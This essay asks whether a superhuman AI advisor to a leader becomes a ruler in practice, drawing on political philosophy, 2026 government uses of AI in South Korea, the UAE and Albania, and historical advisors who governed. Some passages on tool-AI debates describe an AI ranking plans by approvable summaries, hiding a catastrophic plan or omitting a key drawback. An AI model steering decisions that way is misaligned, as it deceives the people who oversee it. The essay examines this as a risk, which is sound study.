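# Does a superhuman AI advisor become a ruler in practice?

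## What separates an advisor from a ruler?

An AI advisor is an AI system that analyses, recommends or drafts for a leader but has no legal power to decide. The leader may be one person, such as a president, or a body, such as a cabinet or a board. Keeping a superhuman AI in this role is one proposal for getting its benefits in government without making it a dictator. Philosophers have long objected to unaccountable rule, even by someone wise and well-meaning. These objections seem not to apply to an advisor, because it does not rule.

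Suppose a president receives thirty recommendations a week from a superhuman AI advisor, each with its reasons. The president can refuse any of them without anyone losing their job. In the first year, the president rejects a dozen and chooses another course, nearly always with worse results, as far as anyone can tell. By the third year, the president quickly signs all thirty each week. The constitution hasn't changed, but it is no longer obvious whether the president or the AI runs the country.

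### Counsel, command and control

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes devoted a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) to the difference between counsel and command, which he thought people confuse because both take the form "do this". Someone who commands gives no reason beyond their own will, so Hobbes concluded that a command serves the good of the person who gives it. A counsellor argues from the good of the listener. People can bind themselves to obey commands, but in Hobbes's view nobody has a duty to take advice, because whoever ignores good advice bears the damage. He argued, however, that counsel becomes a command if someone promises to follow it.

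The president in the example has promised nothing, so by this standard the system gives counsel. A statute obliging the president to adopt its recommendations would change that, but a habit of adopting them does not. Hobbes had little to say about a sovereign who always follows a counsellor without being obliged to. He came closest in an aside that listed "the secret counsel of a few" among the things that had kept large popular states going.

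Hobbes wrote that a ruler's counsellors do the work that memory and reasoning do in a single person. Unlike a person's senses, however, counsellors often have interests of their own, so his first condition for a good counsellor was that the counsellor's ends should not conflict with those of the person advised. He also wanted counsellors to reason plainly enough for the listener to see the truth, and he took it as a bad sign when they pressed their advice hard.

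Economics has a more useful pair of terms for the case of the obedient president. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may be controlled by the top executives, who in turn often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below them. Aghion and Tirole remarked that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Someone with formal authority can lack real authority mainly because others have more information. A superior who could always reverse a subordinate will hold back when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

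The president in the example has all the formal authority, but it is harder to say whether any real authority remains. The president defers to the advisor, which means adopting its judgment because it is the advisor's, without having reached it independently. The president no longer overrides the advisor by deciding against its recommendation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, warns against judging a system only by what it has permission to do. A system with no permission to act can still bring things about by influencing the person who has the right to decide.

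### The objections to a benevolent dictator

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill disputed a common saying of his day, that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. His reply is one source of the objections below. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) reviews modern versions of several others and applies them to a superintelligent AI with binding powers.

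- Nobody can verify that the ruler is benevolent. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that rule by guardians demands more knowledge and virtue than any identifiable group has ever shown.
- Nobody can remove the ruler or hold the ruler to account. Accountability takes open reasons, a duty to justify decisions to somebody and a penalty for bad ones, and a dictator can do without all of it.
- Power corrupts, or it passes to worse hands. Mill's example was Rome, where the mild despotism of Augustus prepared people to put up with Tiberius.
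- Subjects become passive. Few people, Mill thought, will trouble to think about public affairs when their thinking can have no effect.
- Being at another's mercy is wrong in itself, even if the master never does any harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination: someone has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in your life, whether or not they use it.
- Wisdom gives no right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund's name for the contrary belief is the "expert/boss fallacy".

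An advisor with no legal power claims no right to rule, so the last of these applies to it least. Passivity is still a concern, because it depends on who does the thinking and hardly at all on who signs the decisions.

Mill granted his opponents "one man of superhuman mental activity" at the head of the state, but noted that this was a large concession, because a good despot would have to follow every branch of the administration in every district with no more hours in the day than the humblest labourer. Software that runs in many copies at once does not face that limit. AI therefore removes the practical obstacle that Mill considered immense, but leaves his main argument, about passivity, unaffected.

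Mill also considered a halfway case, a despot who allows a free press, local self-government and an elected council but keeps absolute power in reserve. Citizens there would hold their liberty only "on sufferance", since the despot could take it back. Mill asked what this despot would do when public opinion turned against him. If he gave way to the nation, he was no longer a despot but a constitutional king. An AI advisor reverses the roles, because the machine handles the general business of government while humans hold power in reserve. By Mill's reasoning, a leader who always gives way to the advisor has become something like a constitutional monarch.

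Rost assessed an AI with binding authority against six requirements, including accountability, openness to correction and non-domination, and found structural failures on four. Much of the trouble arises because each check on the ruler depends on people being able to judge its actions, so the checks weaken together when the ruler is vastly more capable than they are. Rost's verdict does not carry over directly to an advisor, which has no binding authority. But an advisor might raise the same problem, because a leader also has to judge its advice.

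### The case for an AI that only advises

Keeping an AI in an advisory role has considerable advantages. A person has to act on its recommendation before anything happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that letting an AI act directly removes the chance to review its actions beforehand, and can change how fast and how far the consequences spread and whether anyone can undo them. Voters can still remove a president who relies on a bad system, and the next president can switch the system off.

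It is normal for a government to rely on people who know more than it does. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law, the body of rules for government agencies. Those agencies are more expert than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and they may drift from their original goals. Governments still use that expertise, but they have developed rules about what agencies may decide and by what process.

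Refusing good advice also harms people. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper on when it is rational to defer, warns that irrational scepticism towards AI could lead people to reject its judgments in favour of less reliable human reasoning. It discusses a middle position on which an AI's output counts as one reason among others and does not replace the user's own judgment. That seems to be how a good president treats any good adviser, but the position is harder to maintain when the AI's output outweighs all the other reasons nearly every time.

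Writers on AI safety came to the advisory role while looking for a less dangerous form of powerful AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 15* summarises, sorts advanced AIs into types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. The president's system is an oracle in these terms. Bostrom thought it unclear whether oracles are the safest type. People could misuse an oracle that worked exactly as intended, and he listed dependence on a single human among the reasons the types are hard to rank by safety.

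Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a related idea in the early 2010s called "tool AI". His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky said that an agent and a tool both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a human, including the likely side effects and the alternatives. He argued that because these steps are separable, programmers could build very capable systems that stop at the summary, and that such systems would have no motive to trick anyone.

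Critics objected to both halves of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that even an oracle needs goals to answer hard questions, because it has to direct its own search for knowledge and pick one answer from a huge space of possible ones. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* adds that an AI that only displays plans also has hidden dangers. *Tools versus agents*, a post from the same debate, argues that nearly the whole problem lies in the summary. If the system ranks plans by whether humans would approve of the summary, a plan to kill everyone could rank first with the summary "cure all humans". A more realistic example would be a two-page brief on a pension reform that leaves out the one drawback the minister would have cared about.

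Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that the more users trust a tool, the less they check it. In chess, this shift took about two decades. In matches between human-computer teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans picked among moves that the program suggested. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and the work left for humans is largely preparing openings. The essay also predicts that competition will eliminate human review. If checking takes half the time of each decision, no improvement in the AI can more than double the speed, and a rival who drops the checking gets ahead.

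These points apply to some government decisions more than others. A few seconds can matter in air defence but hardly matter in pension reform. Chess players and their programs also share a single aim, to win, whereas much of a leader's job is choosing among aims. The essay was right about the general trend. The strongest models of 2026 do work as agents, so "advisor" is now a role that a government gives to a system that could do more.

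*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that leaders will need AI advice early, despite its risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human brains and institutional timetables stay as slow as they are now. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had happened ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to settle his reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Some of the hardest decisions would also arrive before the most capable AI systems do, so leaders cannot wait for those systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to remove obstacles now, including procurement rules, privacy worries and unfamiliarity. The present standard of advice is not high, they note, because officials choose human advisors largely for personal acquaintance,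 loyalty and ideological fit.

The effect of an AI advisor depends on which system it is and who can use it. A system might help a politician pursue narrow self-interest or refuse to, and it might tell users what they want to hear or push them to question their views. If only a small group has access to the best advice, other people may find it hard to hold that group accountable. Time pressure adds a further difficulty, because a president with 20 minutes to decide needs the AI's help far more than one with thirteen days, but can check far less of it.

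### Four tests

A low rate of overrides does not alone show that an advisor has become a ruler. A doctor may order thousands of blood tests from one laboratory and never reject a result. The laboratory still does not run the clinic, because the doctor decides which patients to test and for what, can repeat a result that does not fit the patient, and can change laboratories. The result also does not settle the treatment, since a frail patient may prefer to go home. The doctor accepts every result because the results are good, and would be a worse doctor for rejecting one in twenty to show independence.

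A high rate of overruling the AI can also mislead. A president might overrule it every week on ceremonial appointments and follow it blindly on war. The doctor stays in charge because of the arrangement around the test, and four questions reveal the arrangement around an AI advisor.

One test is whether the outcome follows the leader's aims when they differ from the advisor's. An AI advisor's "aims" here are the ends its recommendations tend to serve, through its training or its owner's instructions, whether or not it has an inner life. When leader and advisor favour the same ends, their agreement doesn't show who is in control, so only the cases where they differ are informative. If a president cares more about jobs in poor regions than about national growth and makes that clear, both the advisor's plans and the government's actions should change. This is Hobbes's first condition for a good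 counsellor, with the added requirement that someone check it.

One difference is whether the leader can detect bad advice. Caputo warns that officials may be unable to understand an AI's decisions or tell whether these serve their interests. Asking the AI to describe the consequences in advance is of limited help because, as *Superintelligence 15* observes, an AI that misunderstands its user's values, and does not know where it has gone wrong, cannot point out the features that the user would hate. The leader does not need to be able to redo the analysis, just as a doctor can use a laboratory test without being able to do the chemistry. But a laboratory can check its accuracy on samples whose answer it already knows. Much of policy has no equivalent check, because nobody sees the results of the course not taken.

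One difference between an advisor and a ruler is who sets the options. The doctor decided what the blood test would check for. A president who picks one of three plans drafted by an AI may feel entirely free, but has had no say over any plan the AI left out or whether the problem needed a plan this year. The omitted drawback in the pension brief also limited the leader's choice, since a leader chooses among options as the brief describes them.

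One test is whether the leader can dismiss the advisor. A legal right to switch the system off is easy to grant but not enough. Rost adds that the people who hold the power to shut a system down must be able to use it with the abilities they have. They also need some way to carry on afterwards. Branwen's essay compares humans who oversee capable AI to drivers who follow satellite directions and lose the skill of finding their own way. Similarly, if a ministry has let its analysts go, its minister can dismiss the AI advisor only by doing without analysis.

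## Which governments already take advice from AI?

By late 2026 several heads of government used AI in their work, and the United Arab Emirates had built an AI advisor for its cabinet. AI is much more involved in the decision in some cases than in others. In the least involved case, a leader asks a chatbot to check a fact. An AI can also recommend a course of action, or help prepare the papers that determine what ministers discuss and what they read about it. In Albania an AI holds the title of minister, though the title has meant little in practice.

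None of these governments has published evidence that its system advises better than good civil servants do, so the cases can't show how a leader would treat a superhuman advisor. They do show what arrangements governments make when they are free to choose, and how much they tell the public.

### Checking facts: South Korea

On 21 October 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung shared an answer from Google's AI assistant on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". The day before, the first head of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency had attended a Cabinet meeting. Heads of investigative agencies by custom did not attend these meetings, but Lee had been calling for them to do so since January. The opposition objected that the agency might one day have to investigate the president or his ministers, and should keep its distance. According to the answer Lee shared, this objection contradicted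 the Government Organization Act, which places the agency and the Prosecution Service under the president's authority.

Opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini, as Yi (2026) recounts in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and was warned that it could make them look less independent. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, who had received a similar warning, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader asked about Lee's own corruption trials, on hold since he took office, and reported that Gemini had answered in favor of resuming them.

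These answers conflict less than the politicians claimed. An agency can legally answer to the president and still lose some public trust when its head attends Cabinet. Lee asked about the law while his opponents asked about trust, and each side got an answer it could use. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) cites two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who noted that chatbots can respond differently even when the wording is identical.

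Lee said afterwards that he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics were wrong on basic facts and logic. "He only checked facts on laws with the AI," his public relations secretary told reporters. The order of events mostly supports them, since Lee had wanted the agency heads at Cabinet for nine months before he posted anything. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the small Reform Party, asked why the country shouldn't just replace the president with Gemini, but there is no sign that Gemini influenced the decision, so the president kept real as well as formal authority.

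The defence is weaker on the word "facts", because the answer that Lee posted mixed a fact about the law (which agencies the Act places under the president) with a judgment (whether their heads ought to sit in on Cabinet meetings). A leader also learns very little about whether he is mistaken if he asks a chatbot one question of his own choosing after making up his mind.

Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, to find out what others had done and whether to think the complete opposite. Asking for a second opinion is a request for advice, and it gives the AI a chance to change the leader's mind, which Lee's question did not.

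### Recommending and preparing the agenda: the United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* quotes the purposes he gave, including technical advice and "immediate analyses" of these bodies' decisions.

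On 2 September 2026, the UAE Cabinet approved a system called the Cabinet AI Advisor. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, it works through 32 specialised AI advisors. These analyse the programmes, policies and legislation that come before the Cabinet and assess their financial, economic, social and environmental impact. They also compare each proposal with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. After the Cabinet decides, the system works with ministers around the clock to follow up on how the decision is carried out. The official account does not mention the National Artificial Intelligence System, so it is unclear whether the Cabinet AI Advisor is the promised advisory member under another name.

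At that day's meeting, ministers approved rules for autonomous vehicles, an AI curriculum for every school, an ecotourism policy, a move of the government's finance systems to the cloud, and the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements and memoranda. No minister could study all of this closely, which is one reason they might want the help. Ministers in any country rely on officials to summarize such a list and recommend decisions, and the Cabinet AI Advisor now does part of that job.

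The AI may have some influence over which subjects reach the Cabinet, even though its formal role is only to analyse what others bring. The same system also serves the ministerial council, which the government has renamed the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. That council reviews policies, legislation and strategies from across the federal government and sends the Cabinet its recommendations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. The AI can therefore assess a bill twice, first for the council and then for the Cabinet. If it misses a drawback the first time, it will probably miss it again, and ministers may mistake the council's approval for an independent check. The government also aims to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, in which case AI may also have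 helped write the bill. Models of agenda-setting suggest that preparing decisions in this way can give an adviser a good deal of power, even without a vote.

The recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". This is a sensible precaution, because it should keep forged or hostile material out of the Cabinet's papers and, in principle, allow someone to find out what a recommendation was based on. But whoever approves the sources also limits what the Cabinet will hear. Ministers reviewed wage protection, among other policies, on 2 September. If the approved sources on that subject left out independent research on migrant workers, the Cabinet would receive a well-referenced recommendation with a large gap that nothing in the text would reveal. The published description does not specify who approves the sources or whether ministers can add to them. It also omits which company's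 models the system runs on, which matters for who controls the advisor.

At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a second system, which may be the most important part of the announcement but is the least clear. It is meant "to issue Cabinet decisions, within a governed framework", with support from AI agents and from the Cabinet AI Advisor. Its stated purpose is continuity of work and swift decisions. The official wording fits two readings. The system could be ordinary software that drafts the text of a decision, collects ministers' approvals between meetings and publishes the result, in which case ministers still decide each matter. It could also issue routine decisions unless a minister objects in time. Ministers would then hold only a power to refuse, and the AI's recommendation would take effect whenever nobody had the time or interest to use that power. Sheikh Mohammed's own remarks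 were about pace. He said that the government's decisions "are continuous" and that he wanted them faster and more accurate.

The Cabinet still makes the decisions in law, and nothing published so far suggests that the AI has a vote. But of the governments described here, the UAE's is the closest to the president with thirty recommendations a week, because it has made AI advice a regular step in government business. Ministers in Abu Dhabi will receive an AI recommendation with each item they consider, whereas Lee did not have to consult Gemini again.

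### Holding an office: Albania

Albania's AI minister, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Later that year, Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed it to his cabinet and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Opposition members banged on their desks during the presentation in parliament, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

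There is no public sign so far that Diella picks the winners of public contracts, which would go beyond advising. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW that no public evidence shows it has become an autonomous decision-maker, and the government has given no details of its training data, its code or the people who supervise it. Rama's description of Diella has become more modest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) reported his position that Diella would eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate bids. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable but has not fully explained how it will oversee tenders.

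AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* notes that the presidential decree creating Diella's post made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting Diella up and for how it functions. Rama has not handed over much power, because he holds the portfolio himself and the chatbot is its public face.

The opposition challenged the title anyway. Thirty-nine members of parliament from the Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees, on the grounds that the government had invented a ministerial structure and given it powers without any basis in the constitution or in law. The court took up the case in May 2026 and ruled on 8 October. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) summarises the result. The court declared that the use of AI cannot create,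 expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability. It then rejected the request by a majority, for reasons that had little to do with AI:

- The challenged passages had no constitutional effect of their own and laid down no general rule that the court could review.
- The members of parliament lacked the standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state.
- The case did not concern a particular constitutional office-holder whose appointment or eligibility the court could examine.

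The decrees therefore remain in force, and Rama keeps his virtual minister. In its full decision, published on 9 November, the court described Diella as an AI platform and denied that it was an official or a constitutional body, according to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026). Rama's opponents now have a ruling that Diella is not a minister.

The ruling protects formal authority but not real authority, which is more or less unavoidable in a ruling on legal powers. If Diella started ranking the bids for a road contract and an official approved the top one every time, the ranking would decide who builds the road. The official would still hold the power to decide, so no power would have been created or transferred in the court's sense. A legal rule that only humans may decide would not cover this case. The question of who is legally responsible for the outcome would remain,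 and it belongs under accountability.

A more immediate problem with Diella is the alleged corruption at AKSHI, the agency that developed it. Tirana Times reported in *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors carried out a large operation in December 2025 against an alleged criminal network at the top of the agency. They took measures against eight people, including the director general and her deputy. IntelliNews relayed a later report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, that prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. More than €40 million in property, vehicles and money has been ordered seized. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur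 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy and two technology company owners but had indicted nobody. The contracts for Diella's own development were not among the suspect tenders, so the inquiry is not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella. It does undercut Rama's promise, because the people who write the software's instructions and choose its data can take bribes even though the software cannot. Prosecutors think that some of the people in charge were taking bribes over public tenders, which Diella was supposed to clean up.

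### Nobody outside can count the overrides

Other leaders have revealed even less. In September 2026, reporters on Air Force One asked Donald Trump about his personal use of AI. "I use AI. Yes, I do," he said. When they asked how, he said he didn't want to tell them, so we can't tell from his answers whether he consults a chatbot on matters like trade policy or only uses it for things like making pictures.

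In November 2026, a passenger on a train to Cardiff photographed an aide to British Prime Minister Andy Burnham consulting ChatGPT about a speech. The *Mail on Sunday* printed the pictures and said the aide wanted ideas to make the speech more emotive. The government replied that the aide had asked for comments on a finished draft and that the delivered speech used none of them, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026).

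That is the only case here in which a government has said it rejected an AI's suggestions, and they concerned the wording of a party speech. No published evidence shows how often any of these leaders overrides an AI. Lee released only one answer, which matched his own view. The UAE has not published how many of the Cabinet AI Advisor's recommendations ministers accept, amend or reject, and the advisor had been running for only three months by December 2026.

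Figures on how often ministers accept the AI's recommendations would help, although a high rate would not by itself show that the AI was in charge. To find out, officials would also have to record each minister's preference before the recommendation arrives and compare it with the final decision. The UAE's Cabinet confidentiality rules presumably prevent it from publishing such a record item by item, but it could still publish the totals.

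## When have human advisors ruled in practice?

No AI advisor in use in 2026 has run long enough to show who ends up in charge, but human advisors have a much longer record. Several times, people whose job was to serve a ruler have governed for decades while the ruler kept the title. One family of such servants took the throne, and another lost power when one of its members failed in war. In Britain, the arrangement became part of the constitution. Otto von Bismarck dominated German politics for a generation and then lost his post within a few days.

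### The mayors of the palace

The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany, from the late fifth century. The mayor of the palace originally managed the royal household, and the king chose him from among the great families. By the early eighth century the mayor ran the kingdom. Einhard wrote in *The Life of Charlemagne* that the king sat on the throne with his long hair and beard and received ambassadors, but gave them answers that came from other people. Einhard also wrote that the king owned one country estate with a small income, and otherwise lived on whatever allowance the mayor chose to give him.

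Einhard had a reason to exaggerate. Charlemagne had looked after him since childhood. Charlemagne's father was the mayor who took the crown, and the new dynasty's claim looked better if the old kings had been useless. But the mayors' power is not in doubt. When King Theuderic IV died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel left the throne empty, and the government carried on without a king until Martel's sons installed one in 743.

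By then the mayors had their own money and soldiers. Charles seized church lands and used them to support heavily armed cavalry, according to the foreword of a modern edition of Einhard. A king would have needed troops to take power back and land to pay them, but the mayor now controlled who received land. The king also could not easily turn to somebody else. The Frankish kingdoms had once had separate mayors, who might be rivals, but one family had dominated the office since winning a battle at Tertry in 687. Sons now followed fathers in the post, so even a mayor's death gave the king no opportunity to regain power.

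The title of king was harder to take than the power. An earlier mayor from the same family, Grimoald, had put his own son on the throne in the 650s and was killed for it. Charles's son Pepin prepared more carefully, sending envoys to ask Pope Zachary whether it was right for the Franks to have kings without power. The pope replied that whoever had the power should be called king. In 751 Pepin took the crown and had the last Merovingian king, Childeric III, shorn and sent to a monastery.

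Niccolò Machiavelli considered this the normal outcome. In *The Prince*, written around 1513, he argued that a prince who is not wise himself can be well governed only if he happens to hand everything to one very prudent man. He thought this arrangement would not last, because that man would soon seize the state. Pepin's family did take the throne, but more than sixty years after Tertry.

### The Köprülü grand viziers

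In 1656 the Ottoman sultan, Mehmed IV, was 14 and had been on the throne since he was six. Venetian ships were blockading the Dardanelles, the strait that leads to Istanbul, and the treasury was short of money. The palace had appointed a grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, more than a dozen times in eight years, and one vizier that spring lasted seven weeks.

The sultan's mother, Turhan, turned to Köprülü Mehmed Pasha, an official of about 80. Ottoman chroniclers report that before accepting, he required the palace to approve whatever he proposed, leave appointments to him, keep other ministers from acting independently, and refuse to listen to accusations against him. These terms removed most of the ways a ruler might come to overrule an advisor.

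Köprülü Mehmed broke the blockade, killed large numbers of soldiers and officers whom he suspected of disloyalty, and put down the revolt that followed. When he died in 1661, his son replaced him as grand vizier and served for fifteen years, followed by a relative by marriage, Kara Mustafa Pasha. The family held the office without a break for 27 years and revived the empire's finances. Sultan Mehmed, nicknamed "the Hunter", left most of the government to them even after he grew up.

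Even so, no Köprülü tried to become sultan. They commanded the army in the sultan's name, and only the Ottoman dynasty had a recognised claim to the throne. When Kara Mustafa failed to capture Vienna in 1683, Mehmed had him strangled. Mehmed had stayed out of most government business for decades, but he could still have his vizier killed because the men who received the order obeyed him.

This is some evidence that a passive leader can keep a last resort, but Mehmed had not spotted the bad plan beforehand and acted only after a disaster that everybody could see. The defeats continued, and in 1687 the army forced him off the throne too.

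### Ministers and the British Crown

By convention, the British monarch must follow the "advice" of ministers, which makes it close to an instruction. Hobbes thought that counsel becomes command once the listener promises to follow it, and the convention works much like such a promise. A bill still needs royal assent to become law. Assent was last refused in March 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a Scottish militia bill that Parliament had passed. A French fleet carrying supporters of the exiled Stuarts had just set out for Scotland, and her ministers feared that the militia would be disloyal. Anne refused on their advice, so even the last royal veto did not override the monarch's advisors.

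British ministers came to rule in practice without private armies. From the 1690s the Crown depended on Parliament for regular grants of money and for the legal basis of a standing army, so monarchs needed ministers who could win votes there. In 1834 William IV replaced a government that had a majority in the House of Commons. The new prime minister, Robert Peel, failed to win a majority at the next election, and within months the king had to take the old government back.

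The journalist Walter Bagehot wrote in *The English Constitution* (1867) that the monarch had three rights: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. These are the rights of an advisor, although on paper the monarch decides and the ministers advise. In practice, the ministers decide. Bagehot thought the monarch could still be useful, because after a long reign a sensible king would have seen more government business than most of his ministers, and they would find his warnings hard to ignore.

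Hardly anyone in Britain regards this transfer of power as a usurpation, because the advisors who gained it answer to Parliament, and through it to voters. Courts can also examine their advice. When Boris Johnson advised Queen Elizabeth II to suspend Parliament for five weeks in 2019, the Supreme Court scrutinised his advice, not her judgment, and ruled it unlawful.

A president who signs whatever an AI recommends may be in a constitutional monarch's position, but the British case is a poor reason not to worry about that. Power in Britain passed from an unelected monarch to advisors whom Parliament could remove, while here it would pass from a president whom voters can remove to a system that is never up for election.

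### Bismarck's dismissal

Bismarck became head of the Prussian government in 1862 and later the first chancellor of the German Empire. He had much of what Köprülü Mehmed had asked for. Pyta writes in *Zugang zum Machthaber* (Pyta and Voigt 2022), a collection on access to rulers, that Bismarck could spend weeks at a time on his country estates without endangering his monopoly on the main decisions. A son and a son-in-law kept unwelcome visitors away. Emperor Wilhelm I reportedly said that it was not easy to be emperor under Bismarck. Historians still disagree about how far Bismarck controlled him, and Jan Markert argues in the same collection for reassessing the monarch's own rule.

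Wilhelm I died in March 1888 and his son Friedrich three months later, which left the throne to the 29-year-old Wilhelm II. The new Kaiser and his chancellor, Bismarck, disagreed about strikes, socialists and Russia, but their final quarrel was about ministers' access to the monarch. Bismarck insisted that the other ministers come to him before taking business to the Kaiser, relying on a royal order of 1852 that set out the minister-president's position in relation to them. On 15 March 1890 the Kaiser told him to draft a decree cancelling the order.

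In his letter of resignation, dated three days later, Bismarck defended the order on constitutional grounds. He argued that nobody could take responsibility for the policy of the whole cabinet if each minister could get separate instructions from the monarch. The argument was reasonable, but the order also protected his own position. Bismarck admitted that he had never needed to invoke the order before. While the two previous emperors were alive, his colleagues had known that he had their trust.

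In *Dialogue on Power and on Access to the Powerful* (1954), the German jurist Carl Schmitt read the letter as evidence of a struggle over who could reach the ruler. He pointed out that Bismarck wanted to receive anyone he liked, but denied the Kaiser the right to hear a minister's report unless Bismarck was in the room. Schmitt thought every ruler has this problem, because even an absolute monarch has to rely on reports, and anyone who supplies them, whether a minister or a valet, has a share of the power. Rulers who resent this and look for other informants only become dependent on those instead. Schmitt's example was the caliph Harun al-Rashid, who went round the taverns of Baghdad in disguise to find out the truth. Schmitt allowed that good institutions can prevent many abuses, but he thought no institution can get rid of the people in the ruler's antechamber.

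Schmitt had served the Nazi regime, and interrogators questioned him at Nuremberg after the war. Grimaldi (2019), in *The Solitude of Power. A Reflection on the Political*, reads the dialogue as partly a defence, because it suited Schmitt to say that power lay with the people who had access to the leader and to present himself as someone who had none. But his point about reports doesn't depend on his motives, and Bismarck's career fits it well.

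But controlling access to the Kaiser did not keep Bismarck in office. The historian Lynn Abrams notes that the Kaiser had already asked twice for his resignation and accepted it without hesitation. The army owed its loyalty to the monarch, and the Social Democrats, whom Bismarck wanted to confront, had just won more votes than any other party. Bismarck had hoped for a domestic crisis that would make him indispensable. Instead, according to the German sociologist Max Weber in *Bureaucracy*, he was surprised to see his fellow ministers, whom he had made completely dependent on him, calmly carry on with their work.

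Wilhelm II clearly held real authority, and he used it to dismiss Bismarck, a better strategist than himself. He publicly promised to keep to Bismarck's "wise and energetic policy", as The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported. Within months his government let a secret treaty with Russia lapse, and by 1894 Russia had allied itself with France. Many historians count letting the treaty lapse among the worst mistakes of his reign.

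### What separated rule from influence

Weber thought that a political master, whether a king, a parliament or the voters, always faces trained officials as an amateur faces experts. Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante. Officials add to the advantage of their expertise by keeping secrets, and they prefer a parliament that knows too little to interfere. Weber thought a constitutional king was often better placed than an absolute one, because public criticism gave him a source of information other than his own officials.

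Bismarck's expertise did not keep him in office. The four cases differ more in who controlled the money, the soldiers and the advisor's job than in the advisor's expertise.

| | Mayors of the palace, 740s | Köprülü viziers, 1656–83 | British ministers | Bismarck, 1862–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Theirs | Mostly theirs | Mostly theirs | Mostly his |
| Access to the ruler | Theirs | Theirs, by agreement | Shared | His, until 1888 |
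| Money | Their own | The sultan's | Needs Parliament's vote | Needed parliament's vote |
| Force | Their own | The sultan's | The Crown's, by Parliament's consent | The monarch's |
| Tenure | Nearly hereditary | While the sultan trusted them | While the Commons supports them | While the monarch trusted him |
| Ruler | A figurehead | A boy, later a passive adult | Bound by convention | Old and trusting, then young and impatient |
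| Rival advisors | None of equal strength | Few, after the purges | The opposition | Ministers, generals and courtiers |
| Outcome | Took the throne | Lost their hold in 1683 | Still govern | Dismissed |

With information and access, an advisor could run the government day to day, sometimes for decades, as long as the ruler was content with that. But information and access did not protect the advisor if the ruler changed his mind or a new ruler took over. The mayors were safe because they had their own wealth and troops, and British ministers are safe from the monarch because Parliament controls the money and will not grant it to just anyone the monarch prefers. We can therefore infer little about who is governing now from a leader's power to dismiss an advisor, though that power matters a great deal for whether the arrangement can end.

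Four famous cases can't settle this, because they are famous partly for how visibly the advisors dominated. An advisor who quietly steered a ruler for twenty years and then retired would have left much less evidence, so the record probably understates how much an advisor without an army can do by controlling information.

### Which conditions an AI advisor meets

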